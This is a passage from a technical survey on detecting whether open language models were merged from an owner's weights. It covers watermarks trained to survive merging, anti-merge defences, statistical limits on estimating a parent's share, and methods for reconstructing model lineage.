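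The owner of an open model has to put this preference into the weights, because users control the software. The usual method is watermark distillation, which trains a model to reproduce the probabilities that the watermarking software would have produced. In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) tested how well such watermarks withstand quantization, pruning, merging and fine-tuning. The watermarks can survive mild compression, but merging removes much of the signal. Scharff and colleagues found the same loss with two other schemes. When they merged watermarked models in equal parts with the unwatermarked original, detection fell from nearly 90% to about 7% for one scheme and 2% for the other.

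Their remedy, Merge-Adversarial Training, puts a merge inside every training step:

1. Take a sample of text and compute the next-word probabilities that the original model would give with the watermarking software attached.
2. Draw a share $\alpha$ at random between 0.1 and 1.
3. Merge the model in training, $\theta$, with the original, $\theta_0$, to get $\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta_0$.
4. Measure how far the merged model's probabilities are from the watermarked ones, and adjust $\theta$ to bring them closer.

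The loss for a text $x$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(w(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}))\;\|\;p_{\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where $w$ applies the watermark and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The idea is the same as in MergePrint, but the share varies and the training covers ordinary text instead of one secret input. It is also much more expensive. Scharff and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 5,000 steps, which took about 48 processor-hours, compared with 16 for standard distillation.

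They tested the result in seven kinds of merge. B is the watermarked model, F is a fine-tune of it, and a prime indicates a model without the watermark.

| Scenario | What goes into the merge |
|---|---|
| FF | Two fine-tunes, one for German and one for mathematics |
| BF | The watermarked model and one of its fine-tunes |
| F²F | An FF merge and a French fine-tune |
| FBF | A BF merge and another fine-tune |
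| F²BF | An FF merge and a BF merge |
| BB′ | The watermarked model and the unwatermarked original |
| BF′ | The watermarked model and an outside fine-tune |

Before merging, the new method had no advantage. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected 98.0% of English texts, against 98.7% for standard distillation, and the two models' benchmark scores were also close. Any difference after merging therefore can't come from a watermark that was stronger to begin with. In SLERP merges the new method raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. The table shows the equal SLERP merge of the two fine-tunes, next to whichever of its parents had the higher detection rate:

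| Text | Standard, better parent | Standard, merge | New method, better parent | New method, merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.4% | 34.8% | 36.1% | 47.0% |
| German | 41.4% | 21.6% | 39.8% | 70.4% |
| Mathematics | 25.0% | 8.3% | 28.5% | 53.0% |

Fine-tuning for German or mathematics did most of the damage before the merge. It cut detection from 95% or more to between 14% and 41%, and the new method did not prevent this. With the new method, however, merging then restores part of the watermark, possibly because both fine-tuned models inherited the same watermark, so averaging keeps what they share and halves the changes that each made separately. Standard watermarks did not benefit from this under SLERP, and Merge-Adversarial Training may make the weakened signal recoverable.

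These rates are for single texts, but an owner who can query a suspect model can collect as many as they like. Even with the standard watermark, whose detection rate is 34.8%, the detector would flag about seven of every 20 English texts from this merge. The chance of five or more flags in 20 texts from an unmarked model would be about one in a million, if the false positives are independent. Merging therefore harms the attribution of a single text much more than the attribution of a model. The extra training matters most where the old signal had nearly vanished. In the equal merges with the unwatermarked original, it raised detection from 7% and 2% to about 88% and 87%.

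Scharff and colleagues also checked whether the original model is a fair substitute for unknown partners. At equal shares of the watermarked model, BB′ had a lower detection rate than FBF in 93% of settings, so training against the original usually means training against the harder case. With TIES, however, BB′ was consistently the easier case. The method's benefit also varies, and on the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, with a share of 0.3 in BB′, it raised detection only from 9.0% to 13.8%.

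### Limits of trained marks

An owner has to add a mark before releasing the model, so the method doesn't work for the many merges whose parents carry no mark. If an owner releases a marked version later, people can still merge the unmarked one.

A mark also identifies only its owner's model, so if one of a merge's four parents carries a mark, the other three remain unknown. A text watermark may be even less specific, since every fine-tune of a watermarked model inherits the same pattern. MergePrint scores 100% whether the marked parent's share of the merge is 0.1 or 0.9, so estimating that share still requires the model weights.

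Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge that MergePrint would not survive distillation, because the new model is trained on ordinary answers, which don't include the secret one. Text watermarks, however, can pass to a new model through distillation, as Nasery and colleagues note. This helps an owner who wants to catch any unauthorized use, but a watermark in a model's output therefore doesn't prove that the model contains the owner's weights.

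All the favourable results above come from the teams that designed the methods. Independent tests could give less favourable results, as they did for Instructional Fingerprint. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten schemes, including MergePrint and Perinucleus, against deliberate evasion and found them less secure than their designers had reported.

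A rival proposal is to make a model stop working when someone merges it. Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, argue that marks detect merging only after it has happened. Their defence, PaRaMS, reorders internal units and rescales attention heads, so the model behaves as before but its parameters no longer line up with those of related models. According to *Model Unmerging* (2025), people can often undo this protection. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, report that their method cuts a merge's accuracy by up to 90% and the protected model's by less than 1.5%. MergeBarrier, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging*, also replaces part of each layer with an approximation. In one merge of two Llama 2 13B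 fine-tunes, it reduced the GSM8K score from 62% to 0%, while the protected model's own score fell only from 58.8% to 57.9%. But it changes the model's structure and adds computation. All these defences would also block merges the owner would allow, and if one fails, it leaves the owner no mark to look for.

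## How small a parent's share can be and still be detected

An owner can still look for a model's weights in a merge when the model carries no working mark. How far a builder can dilute those weights before the search fails depends on whether the controlled model, the one the builder had no right to use, is the family's base model or one of its fine-tunes.

### When the base model is controlled

Merging within a family cannot dilute the family's base model. If the parents' shares add up to one, then

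$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \sum_i \alpha_i(\theta_{\text{base}} + \tau_i) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \alpha_i \tau_i$$

A merged model includes the pretrained weights in full, however many fine-tunes the builder combines. Because each parent already includes those weights, a regression may still give the base model a share of zero, as it did for the toy merge. A zero share means only that the builder did not add the base model as a separate parent.

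Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly. *Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) studied merges of Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning moved Laya's weights by 0.44% of their overall length, which leaves a cosine of about 0.99999 with the base model if the change is perpendicular to the weights. Larger models give similar results. *AttnDiff* (2026) reports cosines of 0.9989 to 0.9992 between a merge of three Mistral fine-tunes and each of its parents.

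Exact matches between two models' weights are further evidence of a shared base, because fine-tuning leaves some stored weights unchanged. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, checked 40 public fine-tunes of SmolVLA, a robot-control model. In the median fine-tune, 22% of the sampled weights were identical to the base model's, compared with 0.1% in a model trained from scratch. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that 0.6% to 18.8% of weights were unchanged after training on examples, and 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning. A plain average preserves any weight that none of the parents changed, so some exact matches should survive merging.

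Some merging methods move further from the base model, but the merged models score lower. Hitit and colleagues found that merges made with task arithmetic or TIES generally stayed within a distance of 50 from the base model, even with twelve parents. Two newer methods, TSV-Merge and Iso-C, often moved 100 to 300 away, and further on the 8B models. With twelve parents, TSV-Merge scored on average 2.4 points below the base model, and Iso-C 5.4 points below.

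### When only a fine-tune is controlled

If the builder was free to use the base model, finding its weights in the merge doesn't show that the builder used the controlled fine-tune. That evidence has to come from the fine-tune's task vector, which merging does dilute.

Suppose a builder averages $k$ fine-tunes whose task vectors all have length $t$ and are at right angles to one another. The merge's total change from the base model is

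$$\Delta = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tau_i$$

Its length is $t/\sqrt{k}$, and its dot product with any one task vector is $t^2/k$. The cosine between them is therefore

$$\cos(\Delta, \tau_j) = \frac{t^2/k}{(t/\sqrt{k})\,t} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

This gives a cosine of 0.71 for two parents, 0.32 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred. Each parent's share falls faster, from 50% to 10% to 1%. A fine-tune that took no part in the merge should have a cosine close to zero, so even one parent among a hundred should be detectable. As in the earlier regression, the inspector must subtract the base model first.

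A small share is harder to see next to one dominant parent. With unequal shares the cosine becomes

$$\cos(\Delta, \tau_j) = \frac{\alpha_j}{\sqrt{\sum_i \alpha_i^2}}$$

A parent with a 1% share has a cosine of 0.10 when each of the other 99 parents also has a 1% share, but only 0.01 when one other parent has the remaining 99%. A regression that includes every parent should estimate a share of 1% in both cases.

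### How precisely an inspector can measure a small share

The precision of that estimate sets a lower limit on detectable shares. The calculation below is a theoretical estimate, not a published measurement. Suppose the inspector has subtracted the base model and the fitted contributions of all the other parents. At position $j$, what remains is

$$d_j = \alpha\tau_j + e_j$$

where $\tau_j$ is the controlled fine-tune's change at that position and $e_j$ is whatever the mixture does not explain. The least-squares estimate of the share is

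$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_j \tau_j d_j}{\sum_j \tau_j^2} = \alpha + \frac{\sum_j \tau_j e_j}{\sum_j \tau_j^2}$$

If the errors average zero and are independent of one another and of the task vector, then

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\text{residual size}}{\text{task-vector size}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Both sizes are typical values per weight (root mean squares), and $n$ is the number of weights that the inspector reads. For modelDNA's sample of 524,288 weights and a residual as large as the task vector, the standard error is the 0.0014 mentioned earlier. A share of 1% is therefore about seven standard errors from zero, while a share of 0.1% is less than one standard error from zero and would be too small to detect in this sample.

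Reading more weights reduces the random error. The table shows the smallest share that would lie three standard errors from zero, for three ratios of residual to task vector.

| Residual ÷ task vector | Possible cause | Smallest share, 524,288 weights | Smallest share, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderate noise | 0.4% | 0.004% |
| 3 | Heavy DARE or 4-bit storage | 1.2% | 0.011% |
| 15 | Long further training | 6.2% | 0.054% |

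The figures in the last column are too optimistic to rely on. They depend on four assumptions, all of which real models violate to some degree: the merge is exactly linear, the list of parents is complete, the task vectors are unrelated, and the errors are independent. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes weights in stripes along the rows and columns of a matrix. Errors at neighbouring positions may therefore be correlated, in which case half a million neighbouring weights provide less information than half a million weights with independent errors.

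### Noise from merging, compression and later training

If DARE drops a proportion $p$ of a parent's changes, the noise it adds is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

times the size of the original changes. At $p = 0.9$ this is 3. If the dominant partner in a merge went through DARE at that setting, the residual would be about three times the size of a typical task vector, and the sample would no longer reliably show a 1% share. Monarch-7B's builder dropped about 40%, for which the formula gives 0.82. That agrees with Bin Adil and Aamir, who describe the noise in Monarch as comparable in size to the task vectors.

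Four-bit storage has a similar effect. Bin Adil and Aamir report a cosine similarity of 0.998 between Mistral 7B and its 4-bit copy, and 0.9998 between Llama 2 7B and Nous-Hermes, a light fine-tune. For small angles, distance grows with the square root of one minus the cosine, so compression moved the weights about three times as far as fine-tuning did. This comparison is rough because it involves two model families. Eight-bit storage has a much smaller effect. On Ritch's distance scale, it moved a model by 0.020, compared with 0.258 for four bits.

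Training after the merge adds changes that come from no parent. The table's ratio of 15 comes from continued pretraining, which can change a weight by 0.03 instead of the usual 0.002 or less. If the later changes are unrelated to the controlled task vector, they make the estimate noisier without shifting it. But if they reverse what the controlled parent learned, the estimate will be too low, and reading more weights will not correct it.

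### Related task vectors

The task vectors of unrelated fine-tunes are nearly at right angles, as *DivMerge* (2025) also reports, but the remaining overlap may still be too large for detecting a small share. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared 150 LoRA adapters, each trained on a different document. The mean cosine across all 11,175 pairs was 0.0066, whereas random updates of the same shape would have a mean of zero and a spread of about 0.00002. Document similarity explained only about 1.5% of the variation, so most of this small resemblance probably comes from the adapters' common base model and training method.

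If a true parent is missing from the inspector's list, the regression assigns part of its share to any listed model that resembles it. For task vectors of equal length, that part is the missing parent's share times the cosine between the two vectors. Suppose the missing parent supplied 90% of a merge and has a cosine of 0.0066 with a candidate that contributed nothing. The candidate's estimated share would still be 0.6%, more than four standard errors from zero in the half-million-weight sample. Before interpreting a share below about 1%, an inspector should therefore check what shares the same regression gives to fine-tunes that could not have been parents.

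Overlapping training data makes the problem much larger. Khan and colleagues trained several versions of Laya on mostly the same examples, and the resulting task vectors had a mean cosine of 0.41. At that level of similarity, a missing parent with a 10% share would give an unused sibling an estimated share of about 4%. Reinforcement learning may also produce related task vectors. Zhu and colleagues examined the weights in one layer of a 1.5B model that at least one of two training runs had changed. Both runs had changed 55% to 60% of these weights, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The runs may have changed the shared weights in different directions, but the overlap makes it less safe to assume that the task vectors are independent.

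### How rounding can return a weight to its old value

Most open models store each weight in 16 bits, usually in a format called BF16. It has only a limited set of values, and computers round everything in between to the nearest one. As *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) explains, the gap between neighbouring values near a weight $w$ is

$$2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$$

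The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. A change smaller than half this gap disappears. According to Singh, this always happens to changes smaller than $|w|/512$.

At a base weight of 0.0234375, the gap between adjacent representable values is about 0.000122. Suppose the controlled fine-tune raised this weight by eight gaps and no other parent changed it. In a merge where the fine-tune has a 10% share, the weight should rise by 0.8 of a gap, which rounds to one full gap. At a 5% share, it should rise by 0.4 of a gap, which rounds to zero. Estimating the share from this weight alone would give 12.5% in the first merge and zero in the second.

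The result depends on the format. FP16 is also a 16-bit format, but for weights of this size, the gaps between the values it can represent are one-eighth as wide as in BF16. A 5% share then changes the weight by 3.2 gaps, which rounds to three and suggests a share of 4.7%. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports a difference in training too, with one iteration of reinforcement learning changing 9.21% of weights in FP16 and only 1.16% in BF16.

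Rounding destroys less information when other parents have also moved the weight. If they raised it by 0.3 of a gap, the controlled parent's 0.4 brings the total to 0.7, which rounds up instead of down. Its contribution then changes the stored value, although alone it would have been rounded away. Over millions of weights, such cases keep the average change roughly right, and rounding acts like modest extra noise. For the weight in the example, the typical rounding error is about 0.000035.

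The inspector should therefore not treat an exact match with the base model as evidence that a parent is absent. If nearly all the weights match exactly, a very small share may be impossible to detect from the file, and the inspector should report "undetermined".

### Whether a parent's abilities outlast its signature

Diluting a parent's share would help a builder only if the merged model kept a useful ability after the parent's signature was gone. Khan and colleagues measured the ability side of this trade-off by mixing Laya's base model with a fine-tune in different proportions and testing each mixture on 743 questions.

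| Fine-tune's share | Accuracy | Part of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.9% | 0% |
| 10% | 79.1% | 31% |
| 20% | 82.1% | 47% |
| 30% | 85.1% | 62% |
| 50% | 89.6% | 85% |
| 100% | 92.6% | 100% |

A small share of a parent keeps more of that parent's ability than its size suggests, but a 10% share would also be easy to detect, at about 72 standard errors from zero in the half-million-weight calculation. If accuracy rises evenly as the share grows from zero to 10%, a 1% share would add about 0.6 points, too little for a 743-question test to show, while the weight signal would still be seven standard errors from zero. On these figures, a parent should be detectable in the weights even when its share is too small to add any useful ability, provided that the inspector has the right candidate parents and the noise is moderate.

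Abilities fade at different rates as a parent's share shrinks. Khan and colleagues also trained specialist versions of Laya. An equal mix of the ordinary fine-tune and a specialist kept 75% to 83% of the specialist's gain for three skills, but only 33% for resistance to misleading instructions. Averages of two, three and four specialists kept 75%, 61% and 52% of their gains. These results come from one small model that does not generate text, tested on synthetic questions. The WizardMath merges described earlier are closer to the usual case. In those merges, a 10% share kept roughly a fifth of the possible gain in mathematics.

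The small gains Hitit and colleagues found in larger models are less direct evidence, because they tested the models on general benchmarks rather than on the skill each parent brought. Most of the individual fine-tunes had scored below the base model, so there was often little gain to preserve. Detecting one of these parents in a merge would not show that it had improved the merge.

An inspector also cannot work out a parent's share from the merged model's behaviour. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) mixed a model that answers directly with one that reasons at length, and found that the mixing coefficient reliably controlled the depth of reasoning. But *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) found that in Qwen3 models the change was not proportional to the coefficient. *ACLArena* (2026) describes merges of specialist agents in which favouring one parent generally improved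 its speciality and weakened others. A larger share of a parent usually produces more of its behaviour, but an inspector has to measure how much more for each pair of models.

Weight signatures can outlast abilities because most of a task vector may have little to do with the skill. Khan and colleagues repeated two training recipes with different random seeds and compared the weight changes specific to each recipe. Because runs of the same recipe showed little resemblance, they estimated that only about 3% of a specialist's vector, measured by squared length, came from the recipe and the rest came from chance differences between runs. A weight test therefore mainly identifies the run, which is what an owner needs to prove copying. It would not implicate a developer who had independently trained a model for the same skill.

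This conclusion holds only for inspectors who have the weights, because a merged model can easily keep a parent's abilities after losing an ordinary mark planted in that parent, as the earlier WizardMath results showed.

### Merging a controlled base model with an unrelated one

A builder could dilute a controlled base model only by merging outside its family, which, as noted earlier, usually ruins the result. Two successive matrices show how the damage arises. If model A uses $A_1$ and then $A_2$, and model B uses $B_1$ and then $B_2$, averaging both pairs gives

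$$\frac{A_2 + B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1 + B_1}{2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(A_2A_1 + B_2B_1 + A_2B_1 + B_2A_1\right)$$

In a same-family merge, A and B are nearly equal, so all four products are nearly the same and their average works like either parent. When the models are unrelated, the last two products pass one model's signals through weights trained on the other's. These products add interference, while each model's own computation falls to a quarter of its strength, and the damage grows with more layers.

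Reordering one model's internal units can reduce the interference. The usual approach matches each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model. In *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026) instead look for an order in which the two mixed products almost vanish, leaving both computations side by side in one network. Very wide networks can do this without reordering, but in earlier work that took as many as 8,192 units per layer, 16 times the normal width. The new method needs less widening and can combine a classifier of handwritten digits with one of clothing, but these are small image networks, much smaller than a language model with dozens of layers.

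In *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026) averaged Qwen models of different sizes after padding the smaller one or cutting down the larger one. Merges with the padded model collapsed when its share was between 10% and 90%, but worked when either parent's share was below 10%. Adding up to 5% of a cut-down 32B model to Qwen2.5-3B raised its average score from 54.6% to 57.2%.

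Some of that gain did not come from the larger model's knowledge. In a control test, the 3B model scored 65.7% on GSM8K alone, 68.1% with random noise of matching size and 70.3% with the larger model's weights. Noise produced about half of the improvement on GSM8K, but only about a sixth on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Fan and colleagues also used benchmark results to choose the best share, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

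A standard similarity test would probably miss a controlled base model in such a merge. At a 2% share, its cosine with the merge would be only about 0.02 if the two base models are unrelated and similar in length. *AttnDiff* reports almost the same value, 0.0194, between FuseLLM-7B and OpenLLaMA. FuseLLM learned from OpenLLaMA's outputs but contains none of its weights, so a cosine of 0.02 is not evidence of copying.

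An inspector who has the main parent could subtract it from the merge and look for the controlled model in what remains. Two unrelated base models differ across all their weights, so a 2% share would move the merge by nearly 3% of its length, several times as far as fine-tuning moved Laya. The signal should be strong, but the inspector would have to line up the matrices, layers and units the same way the builder did.

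### An experiment to find the limit

Researchers could find the smallest detectable share by measuring weight signals, output signals and ability on the same merges. They would take a fine-tune with one measurable skill, plant two marks in it, one ordinary and one trained to survive merging, and merge it at shares of 50%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 2%, 1%, 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.1%. At each share, they would make separate merges with the base model alone, with one other fine-tune, and with nine others.

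Using three merging methods and three model families brings the total to 243 merges, which would cost about $36 in computing at the earlier price for 7B models. The researchers would store each merge in BF16, FP16 and four bits, and train some of them further. Testing would cost more than merging. Detecting a 0.1% share at three standard errors takes about nine million sampled weights, even if the residual is no larger than the task vector. Measuring ability to within half a percentage point takes about 10,000 questions.

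Every merge also needs a control in which another fine-tune replaces the controlled model. Some controls should use a copy of that model retrained on the same data with a new random seed, which has the skill but not the original weights. For each test, the researchers would find the smallest parent share at which merges and controls still differ. If the skill disappears at 3% and the weight signal at 0.5%, a builder who dilutes the parent enough to hide it also loses the skill. If the weight signal disappears first for some merge method or storage format, a builder can keep the skill without leaving detectable evidence of the controlled model.

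## What can be inferred when the true parents are unknown or closely related

An inspector can detect a parent's small share only by comparing the merge with the right models. If a parent is missing from the candidate list, the regression still divides the merge among the listed models, and the resulting shares can be badly wrong without looking unusual.

Suppose the toy merge is 60% A and 40% B, but the inspector lists only B and C, the fine-tune that was not part of the merge. If the two shares must add up to one, the best fit is 44% B and 56% C. C gets the larger share only because it is closer to the base model than B is. Adding the base model to the list corrects the shares to 40% B, zero C and 60% base. The merge's first weight is still 0.06 higher than this mixture predicts.

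That 0.06 is A's contribution, but the weights alone can't prove it, because a builder could produce exactly the same model by mixing 60% of the base model with 40% of B and training the result until the first weight rose by 0.06. A large base model share can suggest that a parent is missing. If the parents are unrelated, training a complete merge further usually leaves their shares adding up to about one, whereas a missing parent's share is attributed to the base model. But the builder may have included the base model on purpose, so a large base share is only a reason to look for more candidate parents.

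### Grandparents in place of a parent

AlphaMonarch-7B is a real example of the problem. Its only parent is Monarch-7B, which is itself a merge of three Beagle models. When Bin Adil and Aamir listed Monarch and two decoys as candidate parents, the regression assigned Monarch a share of 1.000 and the decoys roughly zero. The best mixture fitted no better than Monarch alone, so their tool correctly reported a single parent.

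When the candidate list included AlphaMonarch's grandparents but not Monarch, the regression spread the weight over the grandparents and gave one a share of 0.44. Nobody merged that model directly into AlphaMonarch, and the figure doesn't match the earlier merge either, since the largest published share in Monarch's recipe was 0.36. Bin Adil and Aamir call this "ancestry bleed-through". The tool did not label AlphaMonarch a merge, because the mixture improved too little on the best single candidate, but someone who read only the shares could mistake them for a recipe. The shares are still evidence of descent, which may be enough for a licensor whose conditions apply to every later generation.

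Lists of possible parents are often incomplete. Horwitz and colleagues identified 33,870 models on Hugging Face that others had built on, and 1,612 of them were no longer on the site. modelDNA's reference database holds 37 foundation models, so an inspector has to add any fine-tunes that might be parents. Bin Adil and Aamir plan to have the tool suggest candidates but have not built this yet.

Upload dates can shorten the list of candidate parents. Horwitz and colleagues found that the parent was uploaded first in 99.73% of more than 400,000 documented relationships. An inspector can therefore usually ignore models uploaded after the merge, although a re-upload or a late release would have a misleading date.

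### Parents that are nearly the same

A complete list doesn't settle the shares if two of the parents are close relatives. Suppose two fine-tunes, P and Q, changed the same two weights by (0.100, 0.010) and (0.100, −0.010). The cosine between these task vectors is 0.98. A merge of 40% P, 20% Q and 40% base model has a total change of (0.060, 0.002), which gives two equations:

$$0.100\,(\alpha_P + \alpha_Q) = 0.060, \qquad 0.010\,(\alpha_P - \alpha_Q) = 0.002$$

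The large first weight determines the combined share, and only the small second weight determines how to split it. The table shows what happens when rounding or later training shifts one of the two changes by 0.002.

| Measured change | P's share | Q's share | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.060, 0.002), no error | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| (0.062, 0.002) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| (0.060, 0.000) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
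| (0.060, 0.004) | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

An error that moves the combined share by 0.02 can move the difference between the shares by 0.20. For two task vectors of equal length with a cosine of $\rho$, and independent errors of equal size, the uncertainty in the difference exceeds the uncertainty in the sum by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

The factor is 10 in this example and about 12 for the two similar parents of Monarch. For the three Qwen2.5-0.5B fine-tunes with cosines of at least 0.9999, it is at least 141. Measuring the difference as precisely as half a million sampled weights measure the sum would take about ten billion weights, but each model has only half a billion. The inspector should report one combined share for such models without dividing it among them.

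Subtracting a supposed parent's weights from two unrelated models can make them look like siblings. Among the GPT-2 fine-tunes that Li and colleagues collected, one was for Malayalam and another was apparently trained on children's stories. Different people uploaded them, but their changes from GPT-2 had a cosine of 0.965 and were 80 to 100 times as large as those of two other GPT-2 fine-tunes. Most likely, both makers trained from scratch and borrowed only GPT-2's architecture. Subtracting GPT-2 from either model would then leave mostly GPT-2's own weights with the sign reversed. An inspector who finds a very large "task vector" should check that the candidate descends from the supposed parent.

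Exact copies are easier to handle. Horwitz and colleagues keep one model from each group of identical models when they map Hugging Face, and an inspector can do the same with a list of candidate parents.

### A prototype that names several parents

*Stemma*, a 2026 research prototype from the GitHub user NagaYu, is meant to identify a merge's parents as well as estimate their shares. It fits the merge as a combination of candidate models in which no share can be negative and most are zero. The user supplies the candidates and the base model, so a parent missing from the candidates remains a problem.

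NagaYu tested the tool on 20 checkpoints, of which four were merges and the rest were made by fine-tuning, quantization or pruning. Precision is the proportion of reported parents that are real, and recall is the proportion of real parents that the tool reports.

| Merging method | Merges | Precision | Recall | Mean share error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARE | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0004 |
| SLERP | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.027 |
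| TIES | 2 | 1.000 | 0.583 | 0.126 |
| All | 4 | 1.000 | 0.792 | 0.070 |

Stemma reported no false parents, and every parent it missed was in a TIES merge. The TIES scores are consistent with finding one of two parents in one merge and two of three in the other. TIES is the hardest case partly because it discards the changes that lose its sign vote, so a parent can leave less in the weights than its share in the recipe suggests. The settings also favour missing a parent over naming a false one, which is the right preference for a tool that may be used in disputes. Four merges are too few to show how often Stemma would name a model that was not a parent.

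Stemma can also infer which of two models came first, but only when the later one lost information. Quantization, for example, permanently discards digits. Stemma inferred the order correctly for all seven pairs that involved quantization, pruning or an extended vocabulary, and gave no answer for the three that involved ordinary training.

### Why a merge can look older than its parents

A merge can be closer to the base model than either of its parents is. In one case NagaYu measured, the parents were 0.00082 and 0.00161 from the base model, and a 60/40 merge of the two was 0.00068 from it.

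Averaging causes this because it shrinks the changes that each parent made separately. If the parents' task vectors are at right angles and have lengths $a$ and $b$, the merge's distance from the base is

$$\sqrt{\alpha^2a^2 + (1-\alpha)^2b^2}$$

Some value of $\alpha$ always makes this distance smaller than both $a$ and $b$. In the toy family, A is 0.10 from the base and B is 0.20. The 60/40 merge is 0.10 from the base, the same as A, and an 80/20 merge would be 0.089 from it, closer than either parent.

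This misleads any method that assumes models move steadily away from the root with each generation. Biologists often find the oldest point in a family tree by adding an outgroup, a relative known to lie outside the group, and seeing where it joins. A similar method for models compares two of them with a sibling and treats the one nearer to the sibling as the ancestor. A merge tends to be nearer, so the method mistakes it for an ancestor of its own parents. NagaYu found that choosing a better sibling doesn't help, and concludes that the direction of descent for a merge has to come from decomposition.

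### Comparing directions with a third model

Li and colleagues' Witness Overlap, described earlier, avoids this assumption by comparing directions instead of distances. Let $u$ be the change in weights that leads from an anchor model $a$ to a second model $b$, and $v$ the change that leads from $a$ to a third model $c$. The score is the cosine between the two changes:

$$C(a;b,c) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

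The inspector computes the score with each of the two models as the anchor and a relative as the witness, then takes the anchor with the lower score as the parent.

Suppose $p$ is the parent of both the child $i$ and the witness $j$. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the task vectors of $i$ and $j$, and $\lambda$ the length of $i$'s task vector divided by that of $j$'s. The two scores are

$$C(p;i,j)=\rho, \qquad C(i;p,j)=\frac{\lambda-\rho}{\sqrt{\lambda^2+1-2\lambda\rho}}$$

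The method is right when the second score exceeds the first, which happens exactly when

$$\rho < \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

For two unrelated fine-tunes of similar size, $\rho$ is near 0 and $\lambda$ near 1, so the condition holds. Across 1,542 comparisons in 16 families of language models, the median of $\rho/\lambda$ was 0.0008, below the limit of 0.5. The 95.3% accuracy given earlier corresponds to 73 errors, all in comparisons that did not meet the condition. Some involved nearly parallel siblings, and in others the witness had changed far more than the child, in one case by a factor of over 100,000. Averaging over every available witness raised accuracy to 99.4%.

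With a single witness, the method placed the base model above a merge about as reliably as it placed it above an ordinary fine-tune. With every witness, accuracy was 100% for TIES merges and 97.5% to 98.1% for SLERP merges. It was harder to pick the root from a set containing the base model, a merge and two fine-tunes not used in that merge. With uneven SLERP merges, the method found the base model in 13 of 16 families. These tests placed a merge below its root but did not identify its parents.

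They may also depend on keeping the true parents out of the comparison. If someone averages two equally long, unrelated task vectors and uses one parent as the witness, $\rho$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.71, so the condition fails and the method puts the merge above the base model. An inspector who doesn't know the parents can't deliberately exclude them, but can average over many witnesses. With two parents among ten witnesses, the average scores would be 0.14 for the base model and 0.46 for the merge, which gives the right order.

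Averaging does not help determine whether a merge or one of its parents is the ancestor. In the same example, an unrelated witness gives a score of 0 at the merge and 0.5 at the parent, so the method would wrongly identify the merge as the ancestor. Using the base model or the other parent as the witness gives the same wrong answer. Li and colleagues do not claim to determine the direction of descent for these pairs. Upload dates would be a better guide.

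### Trees with one parent per model

Most methods for reconstructing model families allow each model only one parent. *Neural Lineage* (2024) defines the task as choosing the model from which a fine-tune came out of a given set of candidates. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, extended the task to whole families. Their method, MoTHer, has three steps:

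1. Group the models into families by the distances between their weights.
2. Within each family, use kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain, to guess the direction of each link. Extreme values generally become more common in pretraining and rarer in fine-tuning.
3. Find the tree that connects every model with the lowest total distance, adding a penalty for links that run the wrong way.

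If each model is assumed to have only one parent, a standard algorithm finds the best tree quickly. Without that rule, each of 30 candidates could be in or out of a merge, which gives over a billion combinations. Adding a candidate also never makes the fit worse, so a method that allows several parents needs a rule for when to stop adding them.

A merge can distort the rest of the tree as well as lose one of its own parents. Suppose two unrelated fine-tunes are each one unit from the base model and 1.41 units from each other. Their equal average is 0.71 units from the base model and from each fine-tune, so the shortest tree connects all three to the merge. With the base model at the root, the merge becomes its only child and the parent of both fine-tunes, when it is actually their child. MoTHer's direction penalty might prevent this, but Li and colleagues found that its kurtosis rule oriented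 only 74.4% of ordinary parent-child pairs correctly.

In a small test, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen averaged pairs of three image models, fine-tuned the results, and compared them with the average weights of each original model's fine-tunes. The two closest matches were the true parents every time. But the three models were unrelated, so any similarity above zero was a strong clue, and a merge of models from the same family would not provide that clue. Cosine similarity was also a poor measure of each parent's share. An equal merge of the ImageNet and DINO models scored 0.976 for ImageNet and 0.192 for DINO.

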